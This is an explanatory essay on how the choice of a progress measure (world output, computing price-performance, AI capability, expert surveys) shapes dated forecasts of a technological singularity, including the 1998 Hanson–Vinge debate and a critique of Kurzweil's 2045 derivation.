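# Choosing a Measure of Progress for Forecasting a Technological Singularity

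## What a dated forecast of a singularity claims

A technological singularity is a forecast transition in which progress becomes so fast, or minds so capable, that human affairs change fundamentally. Writers have predicted dates for it ranging from before 2000 to the second half of this century and beyond. A timing claim states that the singularity will come by or around a given date. Such claims usually rest on a measure of progress, a quantity that the forecaster believes is accelerating, such as the speed of computer chips, the value of world output, or the frequency of great inventions. Different measures give different dates, and some give no date.

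The question of which measure to use came up in September 1998. The economist Robin Hanson had asked 34 people to comment on the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's description of the singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

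In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) tried to identify what Vinge was claiming. He wrote that most thoughtful people will grant that if our descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years, they may well build superhuman machines and live in a world that is hard for us to imagine. The disagreement was about timing, because Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the transformed world within a few years after that. Hanson found that the argument for this timing was an analogy. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, and humans adapt much faster because they can run simulations in their heads, so machines that run simulations faster still should bring another jump of the same sort. Hanson summarized this as the claim that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved.

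Hanson thought it unclear which metrics of progress were valid, so he tried the one economists usually use, growth in world output (the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year). By that measure, the proposition failed. Growth rose enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, while the processor involved, the human brain, ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computer processors sped up greatly, but growth hardly responded. Anders Sandberg's survey *An overview of models of technological singularity*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives Hanson's estimates of the earlier rise as doubling times for world output of 224,000 years in the hunting era, 909 years under farming, and 6.3 years under industry.

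The programmer Hal Finney (1998) replied the same day in *Re: Singularity*. He doubted that Vinge had any simple relationship in mind. Presumably there is a threshold, and primitive simulation tools fall below it. Finney argued that although many things drove growth in the past, powerful computers could still add to it later, and that the world's computing power could still be too small to matter. He also suggested a different measure, which compares total computing power with total human brainpower. If computing kept growing at the pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of what chips can do) multiplied by economic growth, computers would make up most of the combined total in a few decades. In a further *Re: Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) argued more bluntly that the speed of the day's processors made no difference because they weren't intelligent.

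The threshold reply answers both objections, but if faster computers add almost nothing to growth until they cross some threshold, a century of growth figures is no evidence for or against the theory. The date must instead come from an estimate of where the threshold is and how quickly computers are approaching it. Finney's comparison with brainpower is such an estimate, but he made the large assumption that computers would also acquire problem-solving methods as good as people's, and chip speed doesn't measure progress on those methods.

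Hanson raised another objection in the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). If total computing power is the right quantity, and it keeps growing at its present rate even once it dominates the economy, then the economy would double perhaps every two years. That is very fast growth, about 41 percent a year, but Hanson still wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

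On 16 September Vinge restated his position as two points: superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would make further progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, and the second was that no singularity happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up on the exchange, concluding that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast but didn't include them in his concept of the singularity and wasn't willing to defend them.

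### Where the word and the first dates came from

The word "singularity" is forty years older than that argument. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever-accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Later writers credit the idea to von Neumann, though Ulam doesn't specify which of them put it that way. The passage gives no date and doesn't mention superhuman machines.

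The statistician I. J. Good introduced the ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), defining it as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, which is evidence against his estimate of how near the machine was but not against his argument that machines could design ever better machines. This is common with timing claims, because the date and the mechanism are separate propositions.

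Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied the word "singularity" to Good's mechanism. Enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress, which alone would bring only a glut of technology that nobody properly absorbed.

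Vinge based his window largely on the steady trend in computer hardware, which gives a date only when combined with an estimate of how much hardware is enough. Expert estimates varied widely. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which one minority thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power, while another suspected the gap might be as much as ten. At two years per doubling, the first gap takes ten doublings and closes in about 2012, and the second takes 33 and closes in about 2058. Vinge himself thought that with a gap of ten orders the singularity might never come, because the hardware trend would level off first. He also expected the software to require false starts and experimentation, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was well beyond the brain's power, which means the hardware trend gives at best an earliest date.

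### Nine things the word can mean

By the time Sandberg surveyed the field, "singularity" had collected nine meanings, and he noted that many writers mix several of them:

- accelerating change, meaning exponential or faster growth in technology, with the economy and society changing alongside it;
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of better tools;
- an intelligence explosion of Good's kind;
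- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route;
- a prediction horizon, past which people with today's knowledge can't foresee events;
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as machine or posthuman successors to humanity;
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until something gives;
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow;
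- infinite progress, where some rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date (few people, if any, think this plausible).

Sandberg sorts the most common uses of "singularity" into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Historical data on the pace of change are relevant to a singularity that continues a long process already under way. Sandberg says such data can probably neither support nor dispute claims about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. The same problem applies to Finney's threshold. A graph of world output since the Stone Age, for example, does not measure progress toward an intelligence explosion.

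If the singularity means an inflexion point, it could already have happened. Sandberg cites a study of the history of physics that fits the field's progress to an S-shaped curve centred on 1925.

### Four growth curves, and the one that contains a date

"Accelerating" covers several kinds of growth, and only one of the four in common use produces a date on its own.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so its percentage rate falls as the total rises. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant. It can get very large, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then levels off as it nears a ceiling. Sandberg writes it as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the quantity, X′ its increase per year, K the ceiling and r a constant. Its absolute growth is fastest at the inflexion point, half the ceiling.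 Hyperbolic growth has a rising percentage rate and follows X = C/(T − t), where t is the present date and C is a constant that sets the scale. As t approaches the date T, called the pole, the denominator approaches zero and X becomes infinite.

Take a measure that stands at 100 in year 0 and at 200 in year 10. All four curves can pass through both points exactly. (The logistic curve here has a ceiling of 1,000.)

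| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 250 | 283 | 273 | 400 |
| 19 | 290 | 373 | 342 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 300 | 400 | 360 | infinite |
| 50 | 600 | 3,200 | 865 | no meaning |

Two readings are not enough to distinguish an exponential curve from a logistic one. Even five years later, the curves differ by less than 4 percent, and many economic and historical series have larger errors than that.

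The hyperbola has a property that makes it very attractive to forecasters. Its increase per year is X′ = C/(T − t)². Divide that by X, to get growth as a fraction of the current level, and the constant C cancels:

X′/X = 1/(T − t)

The number of years left before a hyperbolic quantity reaches its pole is one divided by its growth rate. At 4 percent growth a year the pole is 25 years away, and at 2 percent it is 50 years away. A forecaster who assumes the curve is hyperbolic can therefore calculate the date from today's growth rate, without a long data series. The date depends on that assumption, because an exponential growing at the same 4 percent has no pole. It is also sensitive to small errors in the growth rate. Misreading 2 percent as 2.5 percent brings the date forward by ten years.

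The same cancellation explains why each doubling on a hyperbola takes half as long as the one before. Yudkowsky had published an illustration of this, which Hanson quoted on the list on 18 September 1998 as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In it, human-equivalent computers take two years to double computer speed. Running twice as fast, they do it again in one year, then in six months, and six months after that computing power is infinite. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on comes to four years, and a hyperbola four years from its pole has these same doubling times. Hanson objected that the human population had tripled since 1930 without hardware doubling times shortening to match, and that nobody would expect doubling the number of hardware researchers next year to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied, in the same selection by Finney and colleagues,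 that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback and that the scenario was not plausible as it stood.

The hyperbola is also just one case of a general equation for the growth of knowledge that Sandberg discusses, X′ = gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential if φ is 1, any φ above 1 gives a pole, and the hyperbola is the case where φ is 2. The time left before the pole is 1/(φ − 1) divided by the current growth rate, so it depends on φ, which nobody can look up. At 4 percent growth, the pole is 25 years off if φ is 2, 50 years off if φ is 1.5, and 250 years off if φ is 1.1.

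Some economists would exclude every case above 1, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty. A curve with a pole can fit the present and the near future well, then fail when something outside the model takes over, just as singularities in theories of gravity mark the limits of where those theories apply. I find no mathematical reason to prefer the economists' rule, but under Sandberg's defence the date marks a limit of the model rather than the arrival of infinite knowledge.

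He interprets a pole as the date by which the model must have stopped holding, and he places the real transition at some unspecified time before it.

World population is the standard example. Several authors fitted it to a hyperbola, and Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues put the pole, the date at which the curve becomes infinite, in the title of their 1960 paper as Friday, 13 November 2026. Their formula implies growth of about 1.5 percent a year in 1960 and 1,200 percent a year one month before the pole. Population no longer follows the curve, and Sandberg dates the misfit from 1970.

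A model can also have a pole without supplying a calendar date. Sandberg works through one by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning, in which machines join the community of computer scientists and speed up the hardware they run on. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, the model reaches its pole in less than five years at one level of spending, about eleven years at a tenth of that level and more than 21 years at a hundredth. But these periods start when machines reach roughly human ability, and the model doesn't supply a date for that.

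### What the curve is a curve of

The measures forecasters plot fall into four broad kinds. Technological measures track what machines can do or what it costs, such as processor speed, computing power per dollar, and the capability of AI systems. They are the most closely related to the event Vinge had in mind. But they can rise for decades while little else changes, which was Hanson's second objection.

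Economic measures, such as world output or productivity (output per hour of work), show how technology has affected production as a whole. These were Hanson's first choice. Finney doubted that they would be the right metric once new ideas came faster than society could absorb them.

Cultural measures count discoveries or turning points, or track how quickly ideas and public attention spread. In 1993, Vinge offered an informal measure: new ideas had taken decades to spread through the culture when he began writing, but now seemed to take about eighteen months. He acknowledged that this might only reflect a decline in his own imagination with age.

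Personal measures track what a typical person earns and can buy. World output can double while the typical person's income hardly changes, if most of the gain goes to a few people. A singularity in the economic series therefore need not show up in most people's lives at the same time.

It matters whose technology a measure describes, whatever kind of measure it is. Frontier technology is the most capable version that exists, whether or not anyone outside its maker can use it. Generally available technology is what an ordinary person or firm can get at an ordinary price. Finney's example of what machines could already do in 1998 was Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that examined billions of positions and that the public could not buy. If ordinary buyers get a capability ten years after it first exists, a forecast that the frontier will reach some level in 2040 implies that ordinary buyers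 will have it in 2050.

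## Stating the event before choosing the measure

A forecaster who says that the singularity will come by 2045 should first say what will have happened by then, because the event determines which data are relevant. If the event is the creation of a machine that outperforms people at everything, the most direct evidence comes from tests of machines against people. World output might not change at first, since the machine could run inside one laboratory for years before the economy responded. If the event is instead an economy that doubles every year, the forecaster should track output, because a brilliant machine that nobody uses would not produce that growth.

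| Event | Quantity that would show it | Threshold that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Performance and cost of machines against human workers, across all tasks | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply |
| Self-sustaining AI research | Speed of technological progress while AI systems do nearly all the research | More than ten times the earlier speed, within five years |
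| Explosive economic growth | Growth rate of world output | More than 30 percent a year |
| Loss of predictability | How far ahead forecasters do better than a simple guess of "no change" | Less than one year ahead |
| Change in ordinary life | What a typical household earns, buys and does with its time | Typical income doubles within five years |

The first three thresholds come from published work described below. The last two are illustrations, and a forecaster could reasonably choose others. Loss of predictability is especially hard to quantify. Vinge called the singularity a point where people must discard their models, but as evidence that it was getting closer, he cited science-fiction writers' sense of "an opaque wall across the future". A scored record of past forecasts would be firmer evidence.

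Superhuman AI doesn't require progress to speed up. Sandberg formalises a sketch by Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line until it passes the human level. If machines score 40 on a scale where people score 100, and gain 5 points a year, they reach the human level in 12 years. Their annual growth rate falls throughout, from 12.5 percent to about 5 percent, so a forecaster looking for acceleration in that rate would see a slowdown until machines caught up with people.

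### Superhuman minds or a faster economy

Vinge accepted several routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, computer networks, people closely linked to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. In 1993 he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He offered this as a reason to work on amplifying human intelligence. It also means that written tests were already useless for tracking progress toward superhuman intelligence, because a person with a computer could not score any higher.

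Vernor Vinge distinguished a mind that only thinks faster from one that thinks better, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. Processor speed could measure progress toward the faster mind, but not the better one.

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall started from a similar observation and drew the opposite conclusion. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he points out that a person with a pencil and paper can multiply ten-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do unaided. If greater-than-human intelligence is that easy to produce, he argues, its arrival can't be the singularity. Hall thinks smart people and smart machines matter because they get more done, so he proposes measuring the singularity by the growth rate of the world economy, whether the extra intelligence is in people or in machines. Local improvements count only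 if they noticeably change the total.

Either definition could be met without the other. A laboratory could meet Vinge's by building a superhuman mind and keeping it for private research, while ordinary automation could meet Hall's by doubling world output every year. Hall's measure has the better historical record, since economists have estimates of output going back thousands of years, but it could show the event late. Vinge thought the human era might end within a month or two of the first superhuman mind, or within a day or two, and statistical offices take longer than that to publish output figures for a quarter.

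### How much growth is enough

Hall's threshold is growth of 70 to 100 percent a year, up from what he took to be about 5 percent. He derived it from Hanson's history of the world economy, in which growth sped up about 250-fold with agriculture and 60-fold with industry. Hall assumed that this factor shrinks about fourfold each time, so the next jump would be 15-fold and would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one. He calls part of this reasoning a shot in the dark, and two past jumps can't establish a rule for the next. Hanson assumed a jump as large as the earlier ones. Hall quotes him as saying that the economy would then double in a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks to three months.

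Other writers set lower thresholds. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a 2018 essay, called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in a single year.

How much the threshold matters depends on the path. The table shows two paths that both start from growth of 3 percent a year. On the first, the growth rate rises by one percentage point every year. On the second, output follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity after 33 years.

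| Threshold | Growth per year | Doubling time | Years away if growth gains a point a year | Years away on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years | 16 | 27 |
| Davidson | 30% | 2.6 years | 27 | 29 |
| Hall's lower figure | 70% | 1.3 years | 67 | 31 |
| Hall's upper figure and Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year | 97 | 31 |

The choice of threshold makes little difference on the hyperbola, where all four dates fall within about four years, but it moves the date by 81 years on the steadier path.

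Many experts also expect dramatic AI without explosive growth. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI completes years of research in days and can act with the independence of a chief executive. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the fastest scenarios could raise growth to levels not seen since the Second World War. US output grew by a little under 20 percent in the fastest year of that war, well short of Davidson's 30 percent.

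### One year's data, three dates

World output now grows by about 3 percent a year and population by about 1 percent, which leaves about 2 percent for output per person. On a hyperbola, the number of years to the pole is one divided by the growth rate, so counting from 2026, these round figures give three different dates.

| Series | Growth per year | Years to the pole | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 3% | 33 | 2059 |
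| Output per person | 2% | 50 | 2076 |
| Population | 1% | 100 | 2126 |

The dates span 67 years, and rounding the growth rates also changes them. Population growth, for example, is slightly below 1 percent, and using 0.9 percent moves its pole to 2137.

The three dates can't all be right, because output is population multiplied by output per person. If population and output per person both followed their hyperbolas, output would become infinite when the first of them did, in 2076, not in 2059. A forecaster can assume a simple hyperbola for any two of the series, but the third must then follow some other curve.

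A theory of growth can narrow the choice of measure. Sandberg describes economist Michael Kremer's model, in which more people make more discoveries and better technology feeds more people, while income per person stays at subsistence. Population then follows a hyperbola, and output goes to infinity on the same date because it is a fixed multiple of population. Output per person never changes in the model, so it gives no date. In reality, it now grows 2 percent a year, which is good evidence that the model no longer describes the economy.

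All three dates assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate has to keep rising, so testing that assumption takes several decades of data rather than one year's. According to World Bank figures reported by United Daily News (聯合新聞網) in *金融時報調查*, global productivity grew by an average of 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s and 1.1 percent in the 2010s, and is expected to grow by about 0.8 percent a year this decade without a major technological change. A hyperbola growing at 1.4 percent in 2005 reaches infinity in 2076 and should be growing at nearly 2 percent by 2025, but productivity growth fell instead. A forecaster who reapplied the formula in the middle of each decade would have predicted 2076, then 2106, then 2150.

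### How wording moves expert dates

Forecasts based on expert judgment depend just as much on the event being forecast. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will outperform people at everything. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gathered answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves.

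The dates below are those by which the averaged forecast gives a 50 percent chance.

| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest edition of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find the researchers it invited.

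The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would be able to take over. This order may have led respondents to think of the hardest cases.

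Respondents were asked to consider only capability, not economic deployment, so the question's wording gives no basis for reading 2116 as an adoption date or for explaining the gap as the time a new technology takes to spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless treats the occupation date as one that requires deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and included deployment in their estimates.

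A forecaster who wants an adoption date should forecast adoption separately from capability. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50 percent chance that it will actually do half of knowledge work less than ten years after gaining that ability. That puts adoption at this level very roughly in 2044.

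Even with the same definition, forecast dates can depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the probability of an event by certain years, and the other half for the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. For machines doing every task, the first group's 50 percent point was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of the median alone. Pooling answers to the task and occupation questions, it puts the chance of full automation at 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. This range shows the uncertainty better than a median does, but it still combines answers to two questions that respondents seem to have understood very differently.

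None of these dates is for an intelligence explosion, which Grace and colleagues asked about separately. They presented the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology was 20 percent within two years of machines that can do every task, and 80 percent within 30 years. Treating 2047 as the survey's date for a singularity omits the time between the arrival of those machines and the speed-up.

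"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, also covers several events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates are conditional, the expert figures imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (50 percent of 80 percent), and the unconditional even-odds date is nearer 2057.

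The forecasting platform Metaculus asks about a different achievement. Its criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, first require a single system that can reliably pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it. Metaculus can resolve the question on a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers, even if nobody can buy the system. The community median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with a 25 percent chance by November 2027 and 75 percent by December 2041.

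The Metaculus median is about 18 years before the institute's date for experts. The definitions explain some of the difference, since one describes frontier technology and the other describes a tolerably priced product that outperforms strong professionals in every office job. But different people answered, so nobody can say how much. Manifold's traders, using the Metaculus criteria, had an expected date in 2036. An expected date is an average, so a few very late guesses can pull it past the median.

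The institute's use of its own panel as judge also complicates the forecasts. An earlier report from the same project, discussed under *Introducing LEAP*, presented one result as the probability of a scenario, although the institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that the scenario best matched reality. After criticism, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario for 2030, which is different from giving that scenario a 23 percent chance of happening.

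Experts on the 2026 panel also gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans. Their median answers about AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance of it by 2039. Averages and medians aren't directly comparable, but some experts seem to expect a transformed society without AGI as the institute defines it.

When an event is loosely defined, people can disagree about whether it has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers in which 22 percent said that AGI already existed and 26 percent said that self-improving AI did. The sample is small, but researchers who disagree about this aren't forecasting the same event.

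### Criteria for a good measure

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recommends forecasting events that are well defined, possible to judge objectively, likely in the near term, and informative to decision makers. A singularity will rarely meet the near-term condition, so a forecaster needs a measure that is informative in the meantime. In the same study, a small group of experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it would be to answer various research questions. Finding the most useful indicators scored 3.89, while deciding whether to track AI's capabilities or its impact scored only 2.69.

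One of their examples shows what a good measure can do. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess ratings had most of the properties that a measure of progress toward a singularity needs:

- Relevance to the event. A rating estimates who will win at chess, which was the thing Russell and Norvig wanted to predict.
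- Fixed units. A rating point should mean the same in 1995 as in 1965. A count of "major inventions" can rise merely because historians become more generous.
- A long enough record. Thirty years of ratings gave them a trend to extend.
- No ceiling below the event. Chess ratings have no maximum score. A written test on which people can already get full marks can't show how far machines have gone beyond them.
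- Resistance to selective choice of data. Forecasters should fix the series, the starting year and the rules for including data before they fit a curve. The chess forecast is itself a selected example, since people remember it because it came true.
- Movement before the event. Chess programs improved for decades before they beat Kasparov. Household income could stay flat until after a superhuman machine exists, and then it would confirm the event without having helped anyone to forecast it.

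## Technological measures such as computing power and AI capability

Technological measures fall into four kinds. Inputs are what goes into an AI system, mainly training compute, which is the number of calculations used to train it. Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. Capability is what a system can do. Research automation is how much of AI research the systems do themselves. Computing power and its price have the longest records, but using them to predict intelligence requires a further argument, and that argument is the weakest part of the best-known forecast that gives a date.

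### More computing or cheaper computing

The computing power behind an AI system can grow because chips improve or because someone buys more of them. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. Chips had become about 100 times better since Deep Blue, and AlphaGo ran on about 75 times as many processors.

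Growth in computing power that comes from higher spending ends sooner, because budgets are finite. Computing power grew about fourfold a year among the few protein-folding programs for which Thompson and colleagues could find figures. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 19 months, it rises by about 55 percent a year, and spending has to grow about 2.6-fold a year to sustain fourfold growth. At that rate, a $1 million project becomes a $1 billion project in a little over seven years, and a $1 trillion project seven years after that. Anyone who extends a trend in training compute therefore has to say when spending will stop growing, because after that, computing power can grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper.

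Price-performance doesn't have this problem, since buying more computers doesn't raise it, but it does depend on how much the industry spends on research. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites an economic study that found research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept Moore's law going by adding researchers and capital, and it can't do that indefinitely either.

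### How Kurzweil reached 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used price-performance to derive the most widely quoted date for a singularity. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially, and fitted this curve:

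calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, $1,000 buys 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000, and the next doubling takes about 14 months. By 2045, a doubling takes eight months. The curve is very steep, but it doesn't reach infinity at any finite date. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil considered growth laws that do, but he preferred his own curve because finite matter and energy make infinite knowledge hard to imagine. The curve doesn't single out any year, so his date must come from a level of computing that he chose.

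He used the human brain as his unit. The appendix puts the computing needed to imitate the functions of all its regions at 10^16 calculations per second, and the total for ten billion people at 10^26. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19. This thousandfold increase delays the date when $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing only from 2023 to about 2031.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of the calculation from the book:

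1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. One year's purchases will supply 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all living human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26. One year's purchases will then supply 10^35, a billion times the human total.
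4. An expansion of that size will transform human capability, so the singularity comes in 2045.

Kurzweil thought that matching all human brains in the early 2030s would not yet be a profound enough change. AI Impacts could not see why his figure of a billion times human intelligence would be disruptive when one times would not, and suggested that it makes more sense as an upper bound. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) repeats the figure without deriving it. The publisher's summary of a later book by Kurzweil still gives 2045 as the date, but now as the year when people can connect their brains to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold.

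Kurzweil's curve can be tested against an updated chart he describes in an interview, Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. On the chart, computing power rises 20 quadrillion-fold between 1939 and 2023, to 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, with an average doubling time of about 19 months. At that rate, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2023, roughly one seventy-fifth of the 10^16 he had forecast. Inflation and changes in what counts as a calculation make the comparison rough, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Computing per dollar would have had to double about every 18 months to get from the curve's level in 2000 to the 2023 figure, whereas the curve required the doubling time to shorten from 14 months to 11.

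The table shows when one year's purchases of computing would reach various multiples of the combined computing power of all human brains, if the world spends $1 trillion a year. The middle column uses Kurzweil's curve, and the right-hand column starts from his 2023 figure and doubles it every 19 months.

| Multiple of all human brains | Kurzweil's curve | Steady doubling from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
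| 1 | 2026 | 2038 |
| 1,000 | 2034 | 2053 |
| 1 million | 2042 | 2069 |
| 1 billion | 2049 | 2084 |

The curve in the appendix reaches a billion in 2049, later than the "mid-2040s" given in the body of the book. Without the acceleration, it gets there 35 years later. Spending ten times as much would bring the right-hand dates forward by only about five years.

### From hardware to intelligence

All of these dates come from treating computing power as if it were intelligence. Kurzweil knew that it wasn't, and in 2001 he called brain-scale hardware a "necessary but not sufficient" condition. By 2005 he thought that most informed observers accepted the hardware forecast and that the controversy had moved to the algorithms.

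Kurzweil expected to get the algorithms by reverse-engineering the brain. Brain-scanning resolution was doubling every year, and he considered it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the growth in understanding of the brain with the growth of hardware, or measured it in years. This objection is serious because, if understanding doubles every year, researchers who have a thousandth of what they need will finish in ten years, but those who have a billionth will need 30. Nobody has a working model of the whole human brain in 2026. AI developers instead used hardware to train large neural networks on data, and these networks gained capabilities without the brain models that Kurzweil's schedule depended on.

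Thompson and colleagues examined the step more directly. They gathered past records of computing power and performance in five fields and estimated how much performance improved with ten times as much computing power.

| Task | Gain from ten times the computing | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecast | Error falls by 0.33°F | 22 | 94% |
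| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

In each field, performance rose by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, so exponential growth in computing power produced only linear growth in performance. The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while the US weather service's computing power grew by about 48 percent a year.

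The evidence is uneven. The protein-folding estimate uses only five programs, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported computing power. For oil, they planned to study four companies but kept only BP. The BP estimate also depends on a large correction for the easy wells running out, which they put at 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would be worth 228 percentage points at 43 points per tenfold increase, while the correction over those 21 years would be worth 294. A modest error in either would change the result a great deal.

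Software improved over the same decades as hardware, so comparing performance with computing power alone attributes some of the gains from better programs to hardware. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study that found a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power.

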